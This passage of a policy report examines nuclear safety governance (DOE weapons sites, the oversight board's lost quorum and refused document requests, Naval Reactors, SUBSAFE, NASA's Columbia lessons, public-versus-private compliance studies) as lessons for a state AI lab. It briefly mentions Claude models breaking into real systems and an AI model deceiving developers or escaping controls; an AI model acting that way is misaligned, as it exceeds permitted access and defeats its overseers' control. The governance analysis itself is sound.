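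Congress then set up a panel, led by former Lockheed Martin head Norman Augustine and retired admiral Richard Mies, to examine how the government ran the whole weapons complex. Its interim conclusion was that the "NNSA experiment", as implemented, "has failed", as Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014) reported. Augustine and Mies told senators in their *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (2014) that the viability of the deterrent was not in question, but that the government managed it inefficiently and in some cases ineffectively.

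Semi-autonomy had satisfied neither side. The NNSA built up its own headquarters staff while the department kept offices that did similar work, so contractors answered to both. *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE* (Jacobson, 2014) reported in December 2014 that the final report recommended putting the agency back under the department. Congress discussed the idea but left the NNSA semi-autonomous.

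More than 50 reports since the 1990s had already raised concerns similar to the panel's, according to the National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017). Few of these reports led to changes in the department's lines of authority.

### Does more oversight produce safety or paperwork?

Many people who run the weapons laboratories think the department oversees them too much. The National Academies list "wasteful and ineffective transactional oversight" among the problems the panel identified. Transactional oversight means checking each procedure, form and purchase separately instead of checking whether the contractor controls its main hazards. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015) noted a concern that the NNSA's direction encouraged avoiding risk and controlling too much while neglecting results.

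This criticism has some support from Los Alamos, where, after the 2004 stand-down, people signed for improvements they had not made. Signing a form doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and time spent on forms leaves scientists less time to look for hazards. When six offices review the same plan, each may also assume that another has read it carefully.

Defenders of close oversight can point to Y-12, where federal staff reduced their oversight and broken cameras went unrepaired. They can also argue that the amount of paperwork depends on how much power the overseer has. An office that cannot stop a project can do little except comment and request documents, while a regulator that can refuse a licence can ask fewer questions and expect better answers.

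The department's history fits this second argument fairly well. It had many layers of internal oversight, and after each failure the government added reviewers or rearranged offices, but it never gave an outside regulator the power to halt nuclear weapons work. So the complaint about paperwork is a good reason not to give a state AI lab several overlapping safety offices, but a much weaker reason not to give it one strong outside regulator.

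### The board without members

The board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chair left in October. Only Patricia Lee remained, and her term ends in October 2027.

An earlier reform made the vacancies worse. Members could once stay after their terms expired, but in 2020 Congress limited this to cases where staying would preserve a quorum, partly to remove members who did not cooperate with one another. The quorum had already been lost when the acting chair's term expired, so the acting chair could not stay. Filling a seat is also slow. Both members in office in 2025 waited more than a year after nomination to be confirmed, and one started nearly two years into a five-year term.

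Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, but its staff can still inspect sites and write letters. Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the board's status did not affect their daily dealings with it. In April 2026, the board complained to the energy secretary that some career officials had cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering requests (DNFSB 2026).

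The main problem for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was too few nominations, not too little money. The White House asked Congress for $45 million for the board in fiscal 2027, slightly more than the $42 million it received the year before, according to Exchange Monitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). But in November 2026 the Arms Control Association was still criticising the White House, in its *Virtual Briefing* (2026), for not nominating enough members. An administration can weaken a safety agency by nominating too few members, without repealing any law or cutting the agency's budget.

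### The dispute over access

In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied any of its information requests in the previous six months. A year later, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials and called its difficulties with access the most significant in its history. Five of the eight involved ordinary safety information that the department had withdrawn or refused to provide.

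| What the board asked for | When the department refused | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| To listen to the NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | January 2026 | The call was only for the NNSA and its contractors |
| Weekly reports from the federal office at Y-12 | April 2026 | The reports contained internal deliberations |
| To attend reviews of planned infrastructure upgrades | May and June 2026 | The plans were not final and mostly concerned other facilities |
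| The technical reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | June 2026 | The documents were for internal use |
| The schedule of plutonium experiments in Nevada | June 2026 | The schedule went beyond the board's mission |

The Pantex refusal is the most serious of these. The plant, in Texas, assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads. The NNSA had permanently exempted two Pantex facilities from the department's basic rules on analysing accidents, and it would not show the board the technical reviews that supported the exemptions. The department was running the plant, writing its safety rules and deciding when those rules did not apply. In March the NNSA had also paused its support for a review of the electrical testers at Pantex, and the board could not complete it. A faulty tester could send current into a nuclear explosive.

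In a memo of 10 March 2026 to its site managers, the department described the board as "an advisory agency" without power to direct operations. The department argued that board staff had sometimes asked for information about weapons or non-nuclear buildings, which lay outside their remit, and that it had to protect confidential discussions within the executive branch. It told managers who doubted whether a request was proper to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. Sosson, who signed the memo with an NNSA official, said in an April presentation that the department typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year.

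The department is right that the board cannot give orders, but the board has the better case on access. The law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, so the board, not the department, decides what it needs to see. The department made similar claims in 2018, and Congress responded by amending the law to narrow the grounds for refusal and make clear that the board may see internal deliberations.

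The stronger legal argument has not restored the board's access. The board asked the secretary for an answer by 30 May and had received none by 10 July, so it reported the matter to Congress, its main remedy. That same month it stopped publishing many of its routine reports on the sites, at least temporarily, according to *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (Exchange Monitor, 2026). In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) was still reporting on restrictions at the Nevada site.

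In practice, the board's statutory right of access depends on the inspected organisation's cooperation unless someone can compel it, as does METR's agreement with Anthropic. If a state AI lab withheld documents, the law could let its inspector go to court for them, or could make the lab's permission to train models lapse.

### New rules, faster production and fewer staff

The restrictions coincided with a push for more weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that the administration requested $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons activities, up from $24.2 billion, and proposed cutting the cleanup budget from $8.6 billion to $8.2 billion.

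The department is also rewriting dozens of safety, construction and oversight rules under a programme called Project Velocity. Wilden reports in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* that the directors of the three weapons laboratories welcomed it as a chance to cut red tape. But the department stopped using the system through which its own safety experts and the board had commented on drafts. Some of the rules may well be redundant, but without that system the people best placed to identify them could not do so in time.

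On 9 January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended the department's use of the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", according to *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026). The principle requires operators to reduce exposure even further below the legal dose limit where that is practical. Critics in the nuclear industry and in health research consider it too burdensome because it assumes that even very small doses carry some risk.

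The department has also extended its self-regulation to private reactors. Its rules used to cover a few experimental reactors on government property, but a new pilot programme applies them to commercial designs, including some outside the national laboratories. In January, NPR used documents, also covered by Michigan Public (2026), to reveal that the department had rewritten its safety orders for the programme and shared them with the companies but not with the public. The new orders cut requirements for security and environmental protection. The department later published them, and a spokesperson quoted by AIP denied that they loosened safety, security or environmental regulation and said they removed duplicate burdens.

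Staffing was unstable too. The Associated Press reported that in February 2025 the department dismissed up to 350 NNSA employees, then took back nearly all of them within days. When Congress failed to pass a budget that October, the NNSA sent most of its federal staff home without pay for the first time in recent history. DNFSB (2026) noted that the agency's contractors continued nuclear operations. Under the contractor-operated model, the operator's staff can keep working when many of the owner's supervisors cannot. The board asked for regular briefings on changes to the department's workforce, but by July 2026 it had not received the one that was due.

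Fewer outsiders can now check whether the sites are safe, while the department is increasing production and changing the rules. None of this proves that the sites have become more dangerous. Serious nuclear accidents are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety.

External regulation would not have blocked every change, because an outside regulator can still yield to the president who appoints its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has itself proposed dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, after President Trump ordered it to revise its radiation limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and not lowering the bar on safety, according to Fortune (2026). But the commission had to publish its proposal and take public comments before it could adopt the change, whereas Wright had ended the principle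 at the weapons sites with an internal decision. The board had asked to see the memorandum behind that decision by 6 January, three days before Wright acted, and had still not received it at the end of April.

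## Naval Reactors: a state programme with a strong safety record

Naval Reactors oversees the reactors of American submarines and aircraft carriers. Like the weapons sites, it belongs to the NNSA and has no outside nuclear regulator, but its safety record is much better than that of Rocky Flats or Los Alamos. That record is the best available evidence that a state body can hold itself to a high standard.

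Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded the programme in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. It is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy. Federal engineers at its headquarters direct four government-owned laboratory sites, which a contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates. Two private and four public shipyards build or service the ships, and Navy crews operate the reactors.

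### What the accident record counts

In July 2026 the head of the NNSA, Williams (2026), wrote in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that American ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident or a radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a Navy story in The Canadian Record from August 2025, gives the newest figure for operating time, more than 7,700 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so an aircraft carrier with two reactors adds two each year.

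A programme with no recorded accidents can still carry risk. If accidents happened at random with a true rate of one per 2,600 reactor-years, a programme with this much operating history would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record. With the 97 reactors the programme had at the end of 2024 (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025), that rate would mean about one accident every 27 years. The record rules out a much higher rate with some confidence, but not a slightly lower one.

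The claim also leaves out some serious events. Two nuclear submarines sank, the Thresher in 1963 with 129 people aboard and the Scorpion in 1968 with 99, but neither counts as a reactor accident. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that samples from both wrecks, most recently in 1998, showed no release from the reactor fuel. In 1955 a radioactive particle was lodged in a laboratory worker's ear for about nine days, and the worker lost 65% of the hearing in that ear. The injury did not meet the government's threshold for a formal accident investigation, an external dose of 10 rem.

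Other state programmes with similar technology did worse. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho, the SL-1, killed its three operators when one of them pulled a control rod too far out. That July, a coolant leak on the Soviet submarine K-19 gave eight men fatal doses of radiation. Governments owned all of these reactors, so public ownership cannot explain the US Navy's record.

The programme also limited workers to 5 rem of radiation a year from 1967, 27 years before that limit became binding on civilian operators (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities*). That comparison slightly overstates the programme's lead, because the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the same limit for its own sites in 1974. But actual doses have been far below the limit. The average at the programme's Energy Department sites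 in 2025 was 0.005 rem, and nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

Naval Reactors sets its own standards, which can protect it from changes elsewhere in the department. In May 2026, four months after the energy secretary dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, Naval Reactors still described the principle as its policy.

### One office for a reactor's whole life

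Naval Reactors is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. Its headquarters makes all major technical decisions, and its representatives watch the work at laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. Contractors at the weapons sites, by contrast, answer to several federal offices.

Lifelong responsibility also gives designers a reason to care about problems that may appear decades later. Fuel removed from a ship's reactor goes to Idaho, where engineers compare its condition with the designers' predictions. The programme's director, Admiral William Houston, told senators in April that without these examinations the Navy might have to restrict ships when problems arose (Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

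Long institutional memory also helped the programme recently refuel two Los Angeles-class submarines with reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. It had not refuelled a submarine of that class for nearly 15 years. The Army lost this kind of memory when it dispersed the staff of Springfield and Frankford.

### The director's eight-year term

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 in February 1982, as Rickover was leaving, to keep the arrangement from depending on one man. The order, published by the Reagan Library (1982), requires the same person to run the programme in both departments and to have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. That person serves an eight-year term, which the secretaries of energy and the Navy can end early only if both agree.

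A director who expects to serve eight years will probably still be in office when a shortcut taken today causes trouble. The eight-year term also makes it harder to remove a director for delaying a ship. But directors do not always serve the full term. Admiral John Richardson held the job only from 2012 to 2015.

Congress gave the order the force of law in the 1980s and restated this in December 2025 in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), which keeps the order in force "until changed by law". A president therefore cannot abolish the arrangement by signing another order. Naval Reactors also needs only one appointment every eight years, so it is less vulnerable to vacancies than the safety board for the weapons sites.

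### Choosing and training operators

Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join. He wanted people who would say what they thought, and disliked answers meant to please him. He shortened the front legs of the interview chair so that candidates kept sliding forward while answering. Houston still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself.

Officers and enlisted sailors then spend 24 weeks in the classroom, studying subjects such as reactor physics and thermodynamics. They train for another 24 weeks on a working reactor, on land or aboard a moored training ship. They must qualify there before they go to sea, and qualify again on their own ship. Officers must later pass a headquarters examination to become engineering officers, and future captains take a further course at headquarters.

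Operators are meant to understand why a procedure exists as well as how to follow it. This matters most in an emergency that the written procedures do not quite cover. The training is also expensive, because each operator spends almost a year in it before doing any useful work on a ship.

### How problems reach the top

Radiation technicians at the programme's laboratories must stop anyone whose work could lead to a "deficiency", which means any work with radiation that could have been done better, even if nobody was at risk. More serious deficiencies are called "incidents" and are reported to headquarters and then to the director. As performance improved, the programme began to classify smaller and smaller faults as incidents, so the director continued to receive reports. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this makes counting incidents an impractical way to judge progress.

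Inspectors have their own reporting line to the director. Each laboratory site has a government representative who reports to the director, with at least one assistant who audits radiation work full-time. Rickover also required a carbon copy of every letter his engineers drafted, so that he saw their views before their managers could soften them.

Rickover wanted to be able to name the person responsible for any failure. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) quotes his view of responsibility: "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." In 1999, the Rudman panel found that the Department of Energy lacked this clear individual responsibility.

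Shipyards and other parts of the Navy are responsible for most ship delivery dates, so an engineer at Naval Reactors can reject a faulty component without reporting to the person whose ship will be late. The separation is incomplete, because the programme also has to deliver reactors for the Columbia class of missile submarines, the Navy's top purchasing priority, and the director has to defend the programme's budget. Safety therefore depends heavily on the director's willingness to put it first when these duties conflict.

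### SUBSAFE after the Thresher

The Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep dive off New England. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed in the engine room and let in seawater, which damaged electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. The crew then could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface. Tests on a sister ship showed that ice could block the high-pressure air lines used to empty the tanks.

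The shipyard had already found faulty pipe joints during the submarine's last overhaul. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. Workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and about 14% were substandard. If the others were similar, more than 400 joints could have been faulty, but the shipyard did not test the rest.

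By the end of 1963 the Navy had created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It is separate from Naval Reactors and covers only the parts of a submarine that keep seawater out or help the crew recover from flooding. To certify a submarine, the Navy needs records showing that each of these parts has the right design, material and workmanship and has passed its tests. If a shipyard later opens a certified system for repairs, it must document the work and prove again that the system meets the requirements.

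Three offices divide the authority. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a safety and quality office checks that the work meets the requirements. The head of the technical authority explained this arrangement to a congressional committee in October 2003 (Sullivan 2003). If a valve fails its test a week before a submarine is due to sail, the programme manager can choose between repairs that the technical authority accepts, but cannot decide to sail with the faulty valve.

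The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion. The Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed part of the required work to return it to service sooner. Nobody knows for certain why it sank, so certification might not have saved it.

Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats or wartime conditions, and only three of the 16 came after 1945. It is therefore fairer to compare the three losses in the 18 years to 1963 with the one in the following 63 years. This is still a large improvement, although better hulls and navigation may explain part of it.

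The Navy also has to stop using submarines it badly wants when they lose certification. GAO's data on maintenance delays from 2016 to 2025 include submarines that had to stay at the pier because they had lost certification for normal operations and no shipyard had room for them. The Boise lost its permission to dive in 2017, and the Navy did not award the contract for its overhaul until 2024. This is better evidence of an ability to stop than anything from the private AI labs.

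But certification is only as reliable as the records behind it. Starting in 1985, long after SUBSAFE was in place, the head of testing at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength results for submarine hull steel for about three decades. The foundry's owner discovered this only in 2017. No submarine sank as a result, but the Navy spent heavily on checking the affected parts.

### The comparison with NASA

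NASA is a useful comparison because it is also a public body with skilled engineers, dangerous machines and heavy reliance on contractors. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the left wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

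The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published in August 2003, compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE and found large differences in how they handled safety.

| Practice | Navy programmes | Space shuttle programme |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxing a safety requirement | The programme manager needs approval from the technical authority and the office that verifies compliance | The programme could waive requirements more easily |
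| Checking compliance | A separate organisation checks | The programme controlled both engineering and safety |
| Handling disagreement | Managers look for minority opinions and examine the issue themselves if nobody objects | Engineers' concerns about the wing did not change managers' decisions |
| Recording technical advice | Formal written letters that other engineers review | Often slide presentations |
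| Learning from accidents | Regular training based on past failures | Mostly informal |

Since 1996, Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of NASA's 1986 Challenger shuttle accident, while NASA had no comparable programme for its own engineers. The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would control requirements and waivers and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

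NASA had begun studying the Navy before the accident. A joint team started work in August 2002. Its first volume, NASA (2002), covered submarine safety, and its second, NASA (2003), covered Naval Reactors. The team contrasted the Navy's firm requirements and regular audits with NASA's looser system of checks. Because the team included officials from the Navy offices under study, its work was a good source of methods for NASA to copy but not an independent test of whether the Navy always followed them.

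NASA adopted some of the Navy's practices. In December 2003 the two organisations agreed to join each other's engineering investigations (NASA, 2003). They later agreed to take part in each other's audits. NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, told SpaceNews that the purpose was to learn how the Navy verified compliance with safety rules.

The two Navy programmes organise safety somewhat differently. SUBSAFE relies on a separate office to check the work. Admiral Frank Bowman, then director of Naval Reactors, told Congress in 2003 that safety there was part of every engineer's job rather than the task of a separate department. So a separate safety office may not be essential, but someone with technical knowledge must be able to refuse a request from the person responsible for the schedule.

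### How much would transfer to an AI lab

Naval reactors change slowly. The Navy tried two designs in the 1950s, chose pressurised water over liquid metal as the coolant, and has kept to that choice ever since. A Virginia-class submarine's reactor is meant to last 33 years without refuelling. This pace gives engineers time to improve procedures after each mistake, and crews can follow those procedures word for word. A frontier AI lab, by contrast, may replace its best model within months, so tests written for one model may miss the dangers of the next.

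Some work at an AI lab does repeat, however. Every lab has to store model weights, approve training runs and isolate test machines from the internet. The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems began with a misconfigured connection, the kind of error a written checklist and a second person can catch.

The hazard is also easier to measure in a reactor than in an AI model. Scientists still disagree about the effect of very small doses of radiation, but a dosimeter records how much a worker has received, and managers can set a limit. AI labs have no comparable instrument for a model's tendency to deceive its developers or escape its controls. Even without one, they could require staff to report small departures from procedure.

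Safety and usefulness are also more closely linked for naval reactors than for AI. A submarine crew lives beside its reactor and needs it for air, water and propulsion, so an unreliable reactor is a military weakness. An AI model can be commercially or militarily useful while creating risks for people with no connection to the lab.

The programme's money and staff were also easier to protect. Williams writes that Rickover was widely despised in the Navy and the defence industry but deeply respected in Congress. The programme has its own line in the federal budget, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* puts its 2026 funding at $2.134 billion and the 2027 request at about $2.394 billion. No private company sells nuclear submarines on the open market, so the Navy can delay one without losing customers to a faster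 rival. Even so, Houston told senators that recruiting was getting harder and that many important buildings dated from the programme's early years. An AI lab would face much stronger competition for staff and much more pressure to move quickly.

### Self-regulation in secret

Naval Reactors passes three of the four tests fairly well, but no independent body enforces its nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed some of its new designs, but only as an adviser. Much of the technology is secret, and the programme writes most of what the public can read about its performance.

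Outsiders have checked parts of the record. Congress's auditors examined the laboratories for 14 months and concluded in 1991 that the laboratories measured radiation exposure accurately. The Environmental Protection Agency surveyed harbours and agreed with the Navy that nuclear-powered ships had done no harm there, but its latest reports date from 2005. States have also done their own monitoring. In 2003 the safety board for the weapons sites, which does not oversee naval reactors, praised the programme's commitment to protecting the public. It based that judgement on the programme's own reports and the benchmarking study with NASA (DNFSB 2003).

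In 2014, a sailor's report exposed cheating that the programme's own audits had missed for about seven years. Navy investigators found that sailors who trained reactor operators in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to qualification exams since at least 2007. The Navy expelled at least 34 people from the programme after a sailor who had been offered the answers reported the others. A state AI lab could copy the duty to report and also give an outside inspector access to its training records, test results and incident reports.

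## Studies comparing public and private operators on safety compliance

The Department of Energy often put production ahead of safety at its weapons sites, while Naval Reactors mostly did not. These two cases don't show how public operators usually behave, and comparisons of many public and private operators doing similar work under the same rules are a better guide. American pollution and drinking water laws allow such comparisons because they apply to both city-owned and company-owned power plants and waterworks.

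### Why a public body may resist its regulator

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) assumes that an operator obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the likely cost of breaking it. It argues that public ownership changes both costs.

A new filter needed to meet a water safety rule costs a city and a company about the same. The company can usually recover the money through its prices, but the manager of a city utility must persuade elected officials to approve higher charges or more spending. The city also has less to lose by breaking the rule. A company that breaks it may lose customers and investors as well as paying a fine, and in serious cases the regulator can threaten to close it. The regulator can hardly close a city's only waterworks, and fining the city takes money from the same public that the rule protects.

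Public bodies also have political allies who can get them an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation. Regulators know this can happen, so they have less reason to start a case against a public body. The theory therefore predicts that public operators will break the rules more often and that regulators will punish them less severely.

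The argument goes back to a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, who concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." They suggested that people who want more regulation may have to leave daily operations in private hands. If they were right, a government would find it easier to enforce strict rules for frontier AI against companies than against its own lab.

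### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on federal Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. They also tested it on Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

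For air pollution, they recorded whether a facility was out of compliance at any time in the year and whether it was a "high-priority violator", a status for facilities that fail to meet core obligations, usually pollution limits. For water, they counted health violations and monitoring violations. A utility commits a health violation when its water contains too much of a contaminant or it fails to use a required treatment, and a monitoring violation when it misses a test, reports late or fails to inform its customers. Monitoring violations are probably the better evidence about management, because a utility has little control over how polluted its river is.

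The analysis compared facilities in the same state and year, adjusting for factors such as size, earlier violations and local poverty. Public operators did worse on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that had broken the rules than private ones, but almost equally likely to impose some kind of sanction. They took formal action against public water utilities slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The study still counts the difference as support for the theory, partly because the data cover nearly every utility of this size. That is not a strong argument, because chance affects the results in any four-year period even when the records are complete.

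The result may not hold for public ownership in general. When the study included every type of large air polluter, the gap between public and private facilities was no longer significant, perhaps because the facilities were too different to compare. The public operators were also mostly local. Only 137 of the 4,329 belonged to the federal government, which would own a US state lab. However, the federal facilities showed the same pattern.

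### The gap for a hundred facilities

In an average year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance. If 100 private facilities had that rate, their odds of being out of compliance would be 11 to 89, or 0.124. The published coefficient for public ownership is 0.14, which multiplies those odds by e^0.14, or 1.15. The odds for similar public facilities would then be 0.142, which is a probability of 12.4% (0.142/1.142). Out of 100 public facilities, 12 or 13 would be out of compliance, compared with 11 out of 100 private ones.

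The second row of the table uses the same method. For water, the coefficients multiply the expected number of health violations by 1.62 and of monitoring violations by 1.73. The table combines these multipliers with the published differences for a utility with average characteristics in Colorado, the median state.

| Outcome | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals out of compliance during a year, per 100 | 11 | 12.4 |
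| High-priority violators during a year, per 100 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Health violations a year, per 100 water utilities | About 3 | About 5 |
| Monitoring violations a year, per 100 water utilities | About 25 | About 43 |
| Clean Air Act enforcement actions that include a fine, per 100 | About 25 | About 20 |

The first two rows compare facilities that had the same record the year before. Violations tend to persist, so a small yearly difference builds up. If the facilities were otherwise identical, the numbers would eventually settle at 13 or 14 public facilities out of compliance, compared with 11 private ones, and seven public high-priority violators, compared with five private ones.

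Most public facilities comply, and ownership is a poor predictor of whether a particular facility will. The largest gap between public and private operators is in monitoring. For an AI lab, the equivalent of a monitoring violation would be skipping a scheduled safety test or reporting an incident late.

### Contrary findings on water and sewage

A larger study of drinking water found the opposite on monitoring. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) used records from 1988 to 2017 for more than 317,000 water systems, including tiny ones at places such as campgrounds and restaurants. Public systems again had more health violations, but they had fewer monitoring violations than private systems. Among systems that supply residents all year, public ownership meant, per 100 systems each year, about one more health violation and ten fewer monitoring violations.

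Size explains much of the conflict. Among year-round systems serving more than 50,000 people, the coefficients imply that public ones had about 17 more monitoring violations a year per 100 systems than private ones. That is close to the gap of 18 that Konisky and Teodoro found after excluding small utilities. The private systems that often fail to test seem to be small ones. *Not a Drop to Drink?* (2018), a study of 168,823 systems, also found that compliance improves faster with size among private systems than among public ones. It links this to public attention, and a secret AI lab would get little of that whoever owned it.

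The missed tests also make the health figures less reliable. A utility that finds dangerous contamination may have to warn its customers within a day and pay for new equipment, while one that misses a test usually only has to submit the sample later. Fu and colleagues suspect that some private operators skip tests when they expect bad results. Many of the private systems that missed samples never sent them in. This doesn't prove that they skipped tests deliberately, but it is one reason the study does not conclude that public water is less safe. An AI lab that tested its models less would also find fewer dangerous capabilities.

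All of these studies depend on the EPA's drinking water database, whose ownership records are unreliable. GAO's *Private Water Utilities* found that the EPA gives states no definitions of the ownership types and does not check what they enter. Random errors would usually make a real gap between public and private systems look smaller, but errors concentrated among small private systems could distort it in either direction.

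Evidence on compliance with the Clean Water Act challenges the theory more directly. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied 1,787 government facilities and 728 private ones in six states between 1997 and 2016. According to their University of Kansas summary, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, municipal sewage plants exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities did, while other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded theirs less often.

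Regulators also took action against municipal sewage plants more often than against private facilities, the reverse of what the theory predicts. After an enforcement action, government facilities committed fewer violations, while private facilities showed no significant change. The private sample was smaller, so the study may have missed a modest effect on private facilities. Still, the result for government facilities is hard to reconcile with the idea that public bodies can easily ignore a regulator. An outside regulator with real powers might therefore improve a state AI lab's conduct even if fines meant little to its managers.

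### Nuclear plants and the profit motive

The pollution studies compare owners but cannot show whether the pursuit of profit makes a dangerous technology less safe. A change in the American electricity market allowed a more direct test. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

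*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) uses difference-in-differences, a method that here compares changes at plants that were sold with changes over the same period at plants that were not. As an invented example, suppose malfunctions fell from ten to six at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the others. The fall of two at the other plants reflects industry-wide changes, so the estimated effect of the sales is the remaining fall of two. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the sales.

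The safety indicators were malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. All improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also generated more electricity. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that both improvements had the same cause: owners who kept the profits had a stronger reason to maintain their reactors well, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

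This is not evidence that private ownership is safer than public ownership, because most of the sellers were already private companies. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) defines the sales as transfers from "regulated, investor-owned utilities". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also supervised both groups throughout. Hausman's explanation depends on that regulator, because safety problems cost the owner more when the regulator can order the plant to close.

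The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. The most cautious reading is that the profit motive did not visibly harm safety at plants under a strong regulator, and may have improved it.

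AI companies have a weaker financial incentive to prevent safety failures than reactor owners do. A reactor fault often stops the plant from generating electricity, but a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test can still go on sale. A private lab would face pressure like a reactor owner's if a regulator could take its models off the market. A state lab that sold nothing would lose no revenue from a shutdown, so its director would need some other reason to avoid one, such as the risk of dismissal.

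Bizet (2017) studied oversight rather than ownership at French nuclear stations and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how carefully they ran the plants. More reported incidents at a closely monitored AI lab could likewise reflect better reporting rather than more danger.

### Rare disasters, harder tasks and smaller budgets

A record of routine violations is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. Suppose a public water utility had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year and a private one had half that. Over the four years of the water data, one would expect one or two disasters at the 3,797 public utilities and probably none at the 480 private ones, which is too few to detect the twofold difference in risk.

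Researchers therefore study common faults and assume that these are more frequent where the risk of a disaster is higher. This assumption is plausible when faults and disasters have the same cause, such as poor maintenance. It is less plausible for AI, where a lab might complete every required test and still miss a danger the tests don't cover.

Public operators may also break more rules because their work is harder or they have less money. A public hospital may have to take patients other hospitals turn away, and a city cannot stop treating sewage while it repairs a plant. Konisky told UPI (2015) that the violations do not necessarily prove that public bodies are more reckless, since they often find it harder to raise money for compliance. The studies adjust for local income and poverty, but these only roughly indicate an operator's budget.

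The remedy for a violation depends on its cause, even if the cause makes little difference to people living near the plant. Stronger enforcement may help if managers are careless, but if they cannot pay for a repair, a fine leaves them with even less money for it. A state AI lab could have both problems, since a government might give it work that private companies refuse and then delay the money for safer facilities. Its founding law could at least fund safety work separately, so that managers could not spend that money on a larger training run.

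## State-funded AI labs that already exist

Several governments already pay researchers to train large language models. Five of these efforts publish enough to compare: Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA, Singapore's SEA-LION, the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi and the work of Shanghai AI Laboratory. None of them is at the frontier in late 2026. Their results show how capable publicly funded models have become, and their safety documents contain the rules that public AI researchers write for themselves.

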